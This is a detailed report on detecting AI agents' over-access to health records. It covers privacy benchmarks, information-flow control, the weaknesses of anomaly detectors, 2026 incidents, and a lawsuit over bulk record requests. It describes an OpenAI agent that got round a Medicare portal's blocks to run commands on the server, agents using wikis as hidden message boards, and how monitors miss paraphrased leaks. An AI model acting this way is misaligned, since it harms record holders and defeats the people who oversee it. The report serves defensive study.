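These error rates are a best case, mainly because the gates' instructions contained the same criterion that the researchers had used to label the tasks. The test measured how well a model applies a clear rule to nine kinds of task. The fixed rule made no errors because it used the labels themselves, but no such label exists for a question like "Why is she so tired?" The gates also judged only one model's calls, and the researchers tested necessary calls under only two of the framings. They did not test what happens when an agent tries again after a refusal, perhaps with a better justification.

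The wider experiment was also simpler than a hospital. Its patients were synthetic, and its tools answered every request immediately. It kept identifiers and clinical data in separate tools, but real clinical notes often contain both, so an agent that reads a note for a legitimate clinical reason also sees the patient's name. The PHI tool returned all ten kinds of identifier together. An agent that needed only a phone number therefore also received the Social Security number, and the experiment counted this as proper access. Each trial involved one patient, so the results don't measure how often an agent would open 4,000 charts when it needed 40.

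All the pressure came from the user's own message, and the experiment did not include prompt injection. The comparison between models is also imprecise, because their reasoning settings differed and two of them were tested with only one wording. Claude made no unnecessary calls in 14,000 trials, which is strong evidence of how it behaves with that wording and weaker evidence of how it behaves with others.

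### Leaks inside the agent's workflow

Two other recent experiments also found much more exposure inside the workflow than in the final answer, though they counted it differently.

*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) contains 62 scenarios about a fictional user whose assistant can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one scenario, she asks it to tell her manager that she is sick, and its search for the details also returns her fertility appointments. The researchers used contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by whether it suits the people involved and the purpose. They applied it at four stages: the user's instruction, the agent's query to a tool, the tool's reply, and the final message.

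Across seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 24% to 40% of scenarios had a violation in the final message, and 82% to 94% had one at some point. The second range should be read with caution because the researchers deliberately placed sensitive data where a careless agent would come across it, and many of the violations were in the user's own instruction, which the agent could not control. Tools that returned too much data were the other main source, and the agents' queries accounted for fewer violations. If that pattern held for patient records, a gate on the agent's calls would prevent only part of the over-reading, and the hospital would also need tools that return fewer fields.

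*AgentSCOPE* also gives a rough idea of how much keyword matching misses inside a workflow. With GPT-5 as the agent, keyword matching detected a violation in 53% of scenarios, while a language model acting as judge detected one in 82%.

Some products divide a task between several agents that message each other. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this arrangement with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Of its 1,000 scenarios, a quarter were in healthcare and half included some form of attack. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. In one audited healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a clean appointment confirmation.

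| Where sensitive data appeared without need | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, several agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answers but increased overall exposure. El Yagoubi and colleagues state that a check of final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the difference between the 68.9% of all runs that had a leak anywhere and the 27.2% that had one in the final answer. The check therefore misses about 61% of the runs with a leak.

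They compared methods of detecting leaks on 1,000 labelled pieces of agent traffic. Canary matching and format patterns together found 18% of the leaks, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. A language model found 92.6%, with a false-positive rate that the paper gives as 4.8% in one place and 6.2% in another. The patterns did badly because agents usually rephrase what they pass on. A hospital that used its existing pattern-based DLP to monitor messages between agents would therefore probably miss most leaks.

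It is debatable whether a message between two agents in the same product counts as a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any field the task didn't need as a leak, which is stricter than HIPAA's rules on treatment. However, the messages and memory persist, and may be accessible to other people or in later sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found that research on agents with persistent memory concentrates more on storing and retrieving it than on controlling or deleting it.

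All of these results depend on who decided what a task needs. Lee and colleagues assigned the labels themselves, based on clinical guidelines. In *AgentLeak*, two experts rated every field, and in healthcare they agreed well (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). *AgentCIScope* (2026) derives its disclosure limits from the privacy policies that govern each situation. A hospital would have to make similar decisions about its own tasks before it could measure over-reading or write a rule for a gate.

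### Information-flow control

A gate checks a call before the data arrive, whereas information-flow control records where data came from and uses that record to check what the agent later sends. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, a version for personal assistants, and tested it on private data such as emails and personal documents. A hospital version might work like this.

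Before the agent starts, the hospital registers Ruth Okafor's chart as protected and lists who may receive it. When the agent reads the chart, software outside the language model marks the agent's context as containing her data. Anything the agent writes from then on inherits the mark, and a summary of two patients' charts inherits both. When the agent tries to send a message, the software intercepts it and applies this rule:

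send if label(content) ≤ label(destination), or if the checker returns "safe"

The labels have three levels, from lowest to highest: outside recipients, the agent itself, and the protected data. Messages to recipients the owner has authorised go through, and messages to blacklisted recipients are blocked. If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". This checker does not receive the conversation, so the person asking for the data cannot argue with it.

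This method has an advantage over ordinary DLP because it compares the message with its source. The earlier sentence about the kidney donor contained no identifier for a DLP tool to find, but a checker with access to the patient's chart might well link it to her. Paraphrase is still the checker's main weakness, according to Shim and colleagues.

FlowSeal, a defence against data leaks by AI agents, was tested against outsiders who tried to get an agent to disclose someone's private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. Some attacks disguised the disclosure as shared work, and others split it across two channels. One existing defence gave the agent a detailed written procedure for checking identity and consent. The most effective attack extracted 75.6% of the sensitive items from that agent, compared with 2.3% from one protected by FlowSeal. Across all eight sets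 of attacks, FlowSeal's leak rate was between 0% and 3.3%. In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, it cut leakage from 34.7% to zero.

The extra computing is fairly cheap. A run cost about $0.109 instead of $0.092 and took 37% longer, largely because the agent retried after each blocked message. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%.

But those tasks did not ask for any sensitive information. In another test, the owner of the data was willing to consent, so sharing was the correct result. FlowSeal delivered only 32.7% of the records, while the other defences delivered between 61% and 86%. Shim and colleagues attribute FlowSeal's low rate to the agent asking for consent less often. This result matters more for a hospital than the 72.4%, because referral letters and insurance claims are supposed to contain patient data. A hospital could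 authorise its regular recipients in advance, which should help, but the test did not measure this.

Shim and colleagues also offer a proof that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker, which is itself a language model, makes a mistake. For unknown recipients, the guarantee therefore depends on that model's accuracy. Replacing the checker with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to zero.

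FlowSeal checks what an agent sends but does not limit what it reads, so an agent could open every chart in the hospital without being blocked, as long as it sent nothing out. FlowSeal does track which protected records the agent has read, which could help an auditor investigate such access.

### Detectors that read tool-call logs

Researchers have also built detectors that examine the log of an agent's tool calls, much as an IDS examines network traffic. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested one on a simulated clinic agent that takes a patient's symptoms, recommends a department and fetches that department's checklist. The detector learns the usual order of calls from normal sessions, along with rules about which symptoms lead to which department. It flags a session that breaks the order or a rule, for example by sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat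 clinic.

With its best language model, the detector had a recall of 96.3% and a precision of 96.7%. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate, but their figures imply about 10 false alarms in 300 normal sessions, or 3.3%. With the weakest model they tried, the same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 36%.

The precision looks high because half of the test sessions were abnormal. If 2% were abnormal, the same detector would have a precision of about 37%, and at the rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier for snooping, about 0.3%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations, including that of *TraceAegis*, and found the same weakness to be widespread. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, between 16% and 86% of the sessions were attacks or anomalies, and no evaluation varied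 the share.

They then ran their own tests on two public collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift is synthetic and includes medical tasks, while AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models on office, travel and banking tasks. One of the detectors tested was Meta's AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set. The last column assumes that 2% of sessions are attacks.

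| Detector | Sessions | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Neural network on the order of calls | AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
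| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

In the third row, the detector would flag 233 of every 1,000 sessions, and about 17 of those would be real attacks.

The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of legitimate work being done. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions included as difficult cases. A hospital agent with unusual but legitimate tasks might therefore trigger false alarms far more often than the average rate.

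A detector that read the full text of each session performed well on AgentDrift, with no false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues traced its success to wording that the synthetic data generator had used in only some kinds of session. None of the detectors they had trained on AgentDrift, including this one, did better than chance on AgentDojo.

The neural network also performed worse with new tools. When the researchers trained it without any medical sessions and then tested it on them, its area under the curve fell from 0.92 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The drop was smaller when they replaced a random fifth of the tool names in the training sessions with a marker for "unknown tool", so that the training included unidentified tools. AlignmentCheck, which needs no such training, scored 0.83 on the same sessions. A hospital that adds a new tool to its agent should probably retest a trained detector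 before relying on it again.

*AgentTracer* (2026) uses a more realistic mix of about 3,000 normal tool calls for each call in an attack. It is designed to reconstruct how an attack unfolded, and none of its four main measures is a false-positive rate.

All these detectors look for agents that an attacker has hijacked or that have departed from their normal workflow. They were not tested on authorised bulk access, and some would probably allow it by design. An agent that opens 4,000 complete charts to find overdue blood tests is still pursuing the doctor's goal, so AlignmentCheck would correctly leave it unflagged.

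## Incidents of 2026 and how they were noticed

In the experiments with agents, researchers already knew which sessions were bad. In a hospital, somebody first has to notice that anything went wrong, and public accounts often leave out who noticed and how. Five cases became public in 2026 that involve both an AI system and a health organisation or its software:

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | Who noticed | When others learned of it |
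|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient spreadsheet uploaded to an AI tool, Johns Hopkins Bayview | 21 September | 21 September | The hospital | Letters to patients from 22 October |
| Patient file uploaded to an AI tool, Loma Linda | 25 May | Not disclosed | The health system | News release on 27 July |
| Microsoft's Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential | Start not disclosed | 21 January | Not disclosed | Press reports by 20 February |
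| Epic's patient portal could omit record views from the audit trail | Start not disclosed | Not disclosed | Epic, in its own tests | Autumn |
| OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | Email to the agency on 10 September, public announcement on 24 September |

Only the Bayview and Medicare rows give the dates of both the event and its discovery. The gap was less than a day at Bayview and about 54 days for the Medicare portal.

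### Patient files uploaded to outside AI tools

On 21 September a worker at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet of patient information to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. WMAR-2 News (2026) reported that the hospital discovered the upload the same day and later notified about 3,182 patients. The spreadsheet covered people treated between May and September and may have listed their names, treatment dates, record numbers, account numbers, departments, medications and providers. The hospital said the spreadsheet contained no Social Security numbers or financial account details.

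The two main news accounts differ on how the hospital found out about the upload. CBS News' *Johns Hopkins Bayview warns patients of data breach* (2026) reports that the hospital discovered it during an internal review, while WMAR-2 News reports that the employee made the upload during one. If CBS is right, some kind of check caught the upload within hours, which would be a good result for the hospital's monitoring. If WMAR is right, the employee may have been using the AI tool to help with the review, and either a colleague or the employee could have brought the upload to light.

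Neither account mentions DLP, although DLP is best suited to this kind of misuse. Exact matching against the hospital's patient list should have worked particularly well, because the file held names and record numbers for thousands of patients and the software would have needed to match only a few rows. A simple pattern might have done worse. A rule that looks for "MRN" directly before a number could miss a whole column of record numbers, because a spreadsheet normally has the heading only at the top.

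The upload went through, so no DLP rule blocked it. The hospital may have had no DLP on that route, its software may have missed the file, or the rule may have been set to raise an alert without blocking the transfer. Either an alert or a phone call from the employee would explain the same-day discovery.

The employee deleted the prompt, the conversation and the document from the tool's history, and the hospital asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. Clearing a user's history doesn't prove that the company has erased every copy from its servers, and neither report names the tool or mentions the company confirming the deletion. The hospital said it had taken steps to prevent similar incidents. It retrained staff and reinforced its rules on unapproved AI tools, but didn't mention any new technical control.

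Somebody at Loma Linda University Health in California accidentally uploaded a file to an external AI platform on 25 May, during a research study approved by its ethics board. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and limited information about orthopaedic care. The health system investigated, asked the platform to delete the file and began reviewing its policies and training. It announced the incident in a news release on 27 July, 63 days after the upload. The report gives no discovery date, so the upload could have gone unnoticed for an hour or for most of those nine weeks. It also gives no patient count and does not mention data loss prevention.

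The Loma Linda file would have been harder for some tools to detect. Its reported contents do not include names, so software that works mainly by recognising people's names might have found nothing. Exact matching could still have caught the record numbers and birth dates. Access-log review would probably not have helped at either hospital, as with most staff uploads.

### A DLP rule that Copilot did not apply

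It is unclear whether any DLP rule covered the upload in either hospital case. Microsoft 365 Copilot customers did have the right rule in place, but the software did not apply it. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that Copilot Chat read and summarised emails labelled confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite Purview's label control. Microsoft traced the fault to a code error and sent a correction to customers worldwide.

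Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." It added that its access controls and data protection policies had remained intact, but accepted that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

The first claim is plausible for human access, because the users had written the emails themselves. But a hospital sets up this rule to keep the assistant from processing emails, even those its staff can already read. A clinician's Sent Items folder may hold years of messages to colleagues about patients. The policies were intact only in the sense that nobody had changed them, since they had no effect on two folders.

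*Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the fault appeared to affect Britain's National Health Service (NHS), because a notice on an NHS England IT support dashboard attributed the problem to a code error. The NHS told the BBC that the fault had not exposed patient data, and that any drafts or sent emails Copilot had processed were visible only to the people who wrote them. That answer rules out one employee reading another's messages, but leaves open whether Copilot summarised emails that contained patient data.

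Microsoft has not said when the fault began or how many organisations it affected. According to ITPro, Copilot Chat first appeared in September 2025. Someone not identified in the reports spotted the fault on 21 January, so Copilot could have been reading labelled emails for up to about four months.

An administrator would have had trouble finding this fault in a DLP log. If Copilot never applied the rule to those two folders, the log would probably have contained no matches for them, just as it would if no one had asked about a confidential email. The hospital could check the rule more reliably by putting a copy of an invented email labelled confidential in every folder of a test account, asking Copilot to summarise each copy every morning, and raising an alarm if it does. Every folder needs a copy because a test using only the inbox would have passed throughout January.

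In June, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) described another security flaw in Copilot, which could have enabled the theft of sensitive data with one click. Microsoft's reassurance about the January fault would not cover this kind of flaw, because a thief isn't entitled to the data.

### Record views missing from the audit trail

Epic tested its software with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, to learn how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records. Epic found that certain configurations of MyChart, its website and app where patients see their own records, could let someone view patient records without the access appearing in an audit trail. Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, disclosed this to the New York Times, according to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes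 Untraceable Patient Data Access*.

Infobae (2026) reported that neither Martin nor Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, claimed that anyone had used the flaw, and that both described the repairs as preventive. This is only partly reassuring, because using the flaw left no entry in the access log. A company can search its logs for signs that most flaws were used, but here a search would be expected to find nothing whether or not someone had exploited the flaw.

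The missing entry would also defeat every method of log review described earlier, because they all rely on log entries. If a patient asked for a list of everyone who had opened her chart, the intruder would not be on it. A hospital would have to look for the intruder in records that MyChart does not write, such as the web server's request log, the database's own log, or the volume of traffic leaving the portal.

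A hospital can use the same records to routinely check for missing audit entries. If the web server delivered 10,000 chart pages yesterday and the audit trail accounts for only 9,700, someone should find out what happened to the other 300. In practice the counts would not match exactly, because one page can produce several audit entries, but a sudden change in the ratio would still be worth investigating.

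Hospitals would probably have to investigate past misuse themselves. Epic could not easily do it for them, because it says it has no direct access to patients' medical data, which the care providers hold. Infobae reports that providers manage more than 320 million records through MyChart. The number of providers that used a vulnerable configuration is not public, and neither is how long the configurations had existed. SC Media reported that the exact bugs remain undisclosed. Martin did not say whether an intruder could also have altered records without leaving a trace, which would endanger patients' health as well as their privacy.

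Faulkner told a conference that Epic had paused most new product development, including hundreds of projects, and that the security work would continue for about six more weeks. A day later, a spokeswoman said the development schedule had not changed since Epic presented it at its user meeting in August. Both statements could be true if the August schedule already set aside time for the security work. In that case, Epic may have known about at least some of the flaws by August, but it has not said when it found them.

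This is the only one of the five cases in which the organisation responsible for the software looked for the weakness before anyone reported misuse. It used an AI model to do so. Attackers with comparable models could run the same search, so hospitals have a reason to install Epic's fixes quickly.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its Statistics Reporting Service is a website where researchers and others look up totals, such as spending on particular medicines. The portal is an ageing system separate from the rest of Medicare, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and it does not contain individual patients' records. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the security of EHRs. But its timeline is much fuller than those of the other four cases, because the Australian parliament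 later published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

As part of a test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent then turned to the Medicare portal at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal blocked some of the agent's requests and that it found a way around the blocks.

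OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, gives the most specific account of the technique. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent opened patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

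OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident at the time. Its staff found it when they reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs, after other OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, though TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives 11 August as the day of discovery. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access. Of those days, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and another 29 before it told anyone in Australia. The figure of 84 days in many news reports is counted from 18 June, the US date of the access.

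OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

More delays followed after the email reached the government. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox where members of the public report security weaknesses. Services Australia's security team saw it about 35 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

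Very little is public about the portal's own monitoring. It refused several of the agent's requests, so it evidently had some preventive controls. No published account mentions an alert, either from the refusals or from what the agent did after getting past them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed at the inquiry with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Kwon has no inside knowledge of the agency's systems, but the tabled documents also support the suggestion. When the email arrived, the agency's staff first had to establish whether the weakness existed, which they probably would not have needed to do if an alarm had gone off in June.

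The agency's security operations centre is staffed around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight once they knew about it. Australia's national audit office had earlier rated the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective", according to CyberMaterial. That rating covered the whole agency and does not explain what happened on this one website.

Ordinary tools might have caught the agent. Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", and a signature-based IDS commonly has rules for attempts to make a web server run commands, a familiar type of attack. Software can also flag a burst of refused requests followed by a successful one. The test file would have been a poorer clue. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal had for years written a temporary image file whenever a visitor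 requested a chart, so one more small file might not have looked unusual.

Martin mainly argued that the agent may not have needed to break in. Archived copies of the site's code suggest that the portal directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. If the agent used it, there was no failed login or stolen password to detect, and the portal's logs would have shown an anonymous visitor using a public page. However, OpenAI's email describes the agent making the server carry out instructions, which reading a public page does not normally involve. Both accounts could be true if the agent entered through the open page and then misused it. The agent's activity log could settle the question, but when Martin wrote in late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released it, and Services Australia had not responded to questions.

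Other details also remain uncertain. The Dutch publication ICT&health (2026) reported that the agent retrieved login credentials, which contradicts OpenAI's email. The government published 18 recommendations from a government review of the incident on 10 November and accepted them all, but did not release the review's findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. The claim that no patient records were involved is better supported than the rest, because it is based on what the portal contains as well as on OpenAI's search.

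Detection at OpenAI has apparently become faster since then. Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that the company now monitors training runs in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model interacts with the internet in a way it should not. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, this monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the state government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. One case is not much evidence, and the 48-hour figure comes from the company, but it suggests that an agent's operator can often detect misuse sooner than the owner of the system the agent enters, because only the operator can see the agent's instructions and every step it takes.

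### What published cases leave out

A collection of incidents includes only those that somebody noticed. Suppose staff at a group of hospitals upload patient files to outside AI tools 100 times in a year, and the hospitals notice 10 of these uploads on the same day and never notice the other 90. Every published case would then show same-day discovery, as Bayview's does. The average detection time in published cases can therefore be short even when most incidents are never detected.

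Evidence of the missed cases can also disappear. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and the firm Asymmetric Security searched public traces for agents that had probed websites, including health sites. They found activity directed at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Mayo said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to its systems or data. ICT&health reported that Transluce described its data as incomplete, and that in several of Asymmetric's cases the activity logs had been erased or made inaccessible. The researchers could not tell from the public evidence whether the agents had seen anything sensitive.

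The law affects which of the incidents that organisations notice become public. US hospitals generally have to tell patients when PHI goes where it should not, which is why the Bayview and Loma Linda uploads are known. AI companies decide for themselves whether to disclose what their agents have done, as Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí* points out. OpenAI acknowledged in September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, but only after a news report about one of the sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). By October the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but only some of those incidents are publicly known.

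Australia may change this, as one of the 18 recommendations is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that the recommendations do not create a duty to report or set a start date. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome such a duty.

Other cases become public only through a lawsuit. In one, Epic (2026) accuses the records network Health Gorilla of enabling companies to obtain patient records by falsely claiming to need them for treatment.

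None of the five incidents is a clear case of authorised bulk access. The Copilot fault comes closest, because the assistant read material that the user could open but that a policy had put off limits. If a hospital's agent opened 4,000 complete charts to find overdue blood tests, the hospital might not be legally required to report it, even if someone noticed. The lack of news reports about such cases is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

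## The lawsuit over bulk record requests made in the name of treatment

In January 2026, Epic, three health systems and the health IT provider OCHIN sued Health Gorilla and several of its clients. Health Gorilla connects health businesses to national networks for exchanging records. The plaintiffs allege that the clients obtained nearly 300,000 patient records by claiming to treat the patients, then used the records for other purposes. The defendants are companies and the people who run them, not AI agents, and most of the claims against them are unproven. The case is still useful evidence about monitoring because the requests aroused suspicion even though they were valid in form and came in bulk.

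### How the networks answer a request

Two frameworks, Carequality and TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), set the rules for how one care provider can obtain a patient's records from another. Together they handle almost a billion exchanges a month, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Epic Sues Health Information Exchange Network Alleging Improper Record Access*. TEFCA, which the federal government oversees, has operated since December 2023. MeriTalk's *VA, Pentagon Join Nationwide TEFCA Health Data Exchange* reported in November that TEFCA had nearly 25,000 organisations and had carried more than 2 billion records.

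An organisation joins TEFCA or Carequality through an intermediary, which TEFCA calls a Qualified Health Information Network and Carequality calls an "implementer". The first five Qualified Health Information Networks included Health Gorilla and Epic's own network, Epic Nexus, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA, DOW Join HHS-Led TEFCA Health Information Network*. The intermediary is supposed to check that an applicant treats patients before it appears in the network's directory.

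Suppose a clinic in another city is treating Ruth Okafor. Its software sends the network a request that includes basic details, such as her name and address, and gives treatment as the purpose. The network passes the request to hospitals that may hold her records. Each hospital's EHR looks for a matching patient and returns what it has, without anyone at the hospital reading the request.

Replies are automatic by design because an emergency doctor may need a patient's history within minutes. But Keeler explains in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that members must release records to any listed organisation that requests them for treatment. The main check therefore happens once, when the organisation joins. HIPAA's minimum necessary standard adds no limit here, because it exempts care providers' requests for treatment.

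### What the record holder can see

Mosaic Health System is a hospital system that may have sent records to some of the accused companies. According to its *Website Substitute Notice*, all of Health Gorilla's clients had given treatment as their purpose. Mosaic did not review the requests manually, and it said there was "no programmatic way" to tell whether a requester had used the records for treatment. It considered intermediaries such as Epic and Health Gorilla responsible for checking the purpose.

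A hospital's log of such a request probably shows the patient, the time, the organisation's name and, unlike the hospital access logs described earlier, a stated purpose. The requester supplies that purpose, and a clinic treating Okafor and a company collecting records for lawyers would both enter "treatment". The field therefore adds nothing to the total variation distance between proper and improper requests.

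A single hospital may also receive too few requests to notice a pattern. The plaintiffs allege that RavillaMed, a company that offers to manage chronic conditions, took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025. If 1,000 hospitals had supplied equal shares, each would have received about 17 requests that month. Epic, whose software answers requests for many hospitals, could see much more of the total.

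The organisation's name in the log can be wrong too. Epic originally accused SelfRx, another company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving over 100,000 records. In June, SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them, and Epic dropped its claims against the company (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). Epic now says the records were taken through SelfRx's entry in the Carequality directory. SelfRx's founder swore that the company itself had requested the records of only 21 patients.

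If that declaration is accurate, someone else used SelfRx's entry to obtain more than a third of the disputed records, and every hospital that answered those requests would have logged the wrong requester. A hospital has a similar problem when many people use agents through one service account.

### The allegations and the replies

The plaintiffs allege that the defendants marketed patients' records to lawyers looking for people to join mass injury claims. A firm preparing claims about a drug, for example, might want to find patients who took it and later developed a particular disease. Epic says the companies also took an unknown number of records from organisations that use other vendors' software, including the Department of Veterans Affairs.

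Health Gorilla denies wrongdoing. It said that it suspended the connections as soon as it learned of the allegations, and that it began investigating how the clients had used the data (Health Gorilla, 2026). In February it asked the court to dismiss the case. According to HIStalk's *News 2/27/26* (2026), it argued that both frameworks require members to try dispute resolution first, and that the complaint shows at most that it should have been more suspicious, not that it knew of deliberate misconduct.

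That second argument depends partly on how much a pattern can prove. A large volume of requests may justify asking a client for an explanation without showing that the intermediary knew the client was lying. According to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms*, Health Gorilla also says that the plaintiffs built their case on facts the company had volunteered during earlier investigations. If so, Health Gorilla had useful evidence that the hospitals' logs did not contain.

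LlamaLab, which retrieves medical records for patients and their lawyers, has denied every allegation. LlamaLab (2026) said that it does not belong to either network, has no connection with the other defendants and has never sold patient data. Its founder complained that Epic treats "speed, innovation, friendship, and AI" as evidence of wrongdoing. Speed alone would be poor evidence, since any company that automates its requests will send them faster than a clerk can.

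The strongest evidence against any defendant is GuardDog Telehealth's admission. In an agreed judgment filed on 13 March, GuardDog accepted that it had obtained records through Carequality by claiming a treatment purpose and had given them to law firms. It had meant to provide remote monitoring and care for chronic conditions, but, in its words, "that did not happen." The judgment permanently bars GuardDog from requesting records through either framework and requires it to delete those it obtained, according to Fierce Healthcare's *GuardDog Telehealth, Epic reach agreement in ongoing fraud lawsuit over health records*.

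GuardDog said it believed that this use was allowed and that Health Gorilla knew about it. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claims to have told it of any use other than treatment, and that GuardDog refused to cooperate when Health Gorilla investigated. GuardDog's admissions don't bind the other defendants, though Keeler points out that the plaintiffs could use them as evidence. The admissions establish that one company misused the treatment purpose, but not how many of the 300,000 records other companies misused.

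The plaintiffs opposed dismissal in late March, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others must face US claims over access to health data* (2026). In late November, The Sequoia Project, which coordinates TEFCA under a government contract, still listed the case as pending in *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*. It listed the GuardDog injunction as granted and SelfRx as dismissed, but no ruling on the motions to dismiss.

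### The signals that raised suspicion

Mosaic says Epic became concerned because of reports from other customers and anomalies in exchange trends. The lawsuit gives more detail, mostly about RavillaMed.

The simplest signal is the number of records a company requests. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* reports the plaintiffs' claim that RavillaMed took another 10,000 records in October 2025, after the 17,000 in August. That seems like a lot for a company with little public evidence that it has patients, but an honest company could request as many if it had just signed a contract to manage care for a large insurer's diabetic members, or if its software fetched every patient's history before a first appointment.

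RavillaMed also allegedly sent back far fewer records than it took. A clinic that treats Okafor would normally produce notes, prescriptions or test results, which her other doctors could request. The plaintiffs called RavillaMed's one-sided exchange atypical of a care provider. This imbalance can also have innocent explanations. A second-opinion service reads long histories and may write one short letter per patient, and a new clinic may connect its software for receiving records months before it can share its own.

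The records that RavillaMed did share are more specific evidence. The plaintiffs allege that these records repeated earlier diagnoses, of kinds that often feature in litigation, but showed no sign of treatment by a clinician. They called such documents "clinical camouflage." A monitoring rule that only counted returned documents would have accepted these as signs of treatment.

To catch them, a reviewer or a program would have to read the documents and check what they add to the chart. An honest provider could still trigger some false alarms, because clinicians often copy old diagnoses forward and badly configured software can send a nearly empty visit summary. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation for a requester that sent thousands of documents without one new examination, prescription or test result.

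Other evidence came from outside the exchange traffic. The plaintiffs say some defendants used shell companies, fictitious websites and sham versions of the National Provider Identifier, the number the government issues to care providers. RavillaMed's website had stock photographs, generic statements and little contact information. Many small practices have poor websites, so this is weak evidence by itself. A provider number is only slightly better evidence, because an organisation can hold a correctly registered number without treating any patients.

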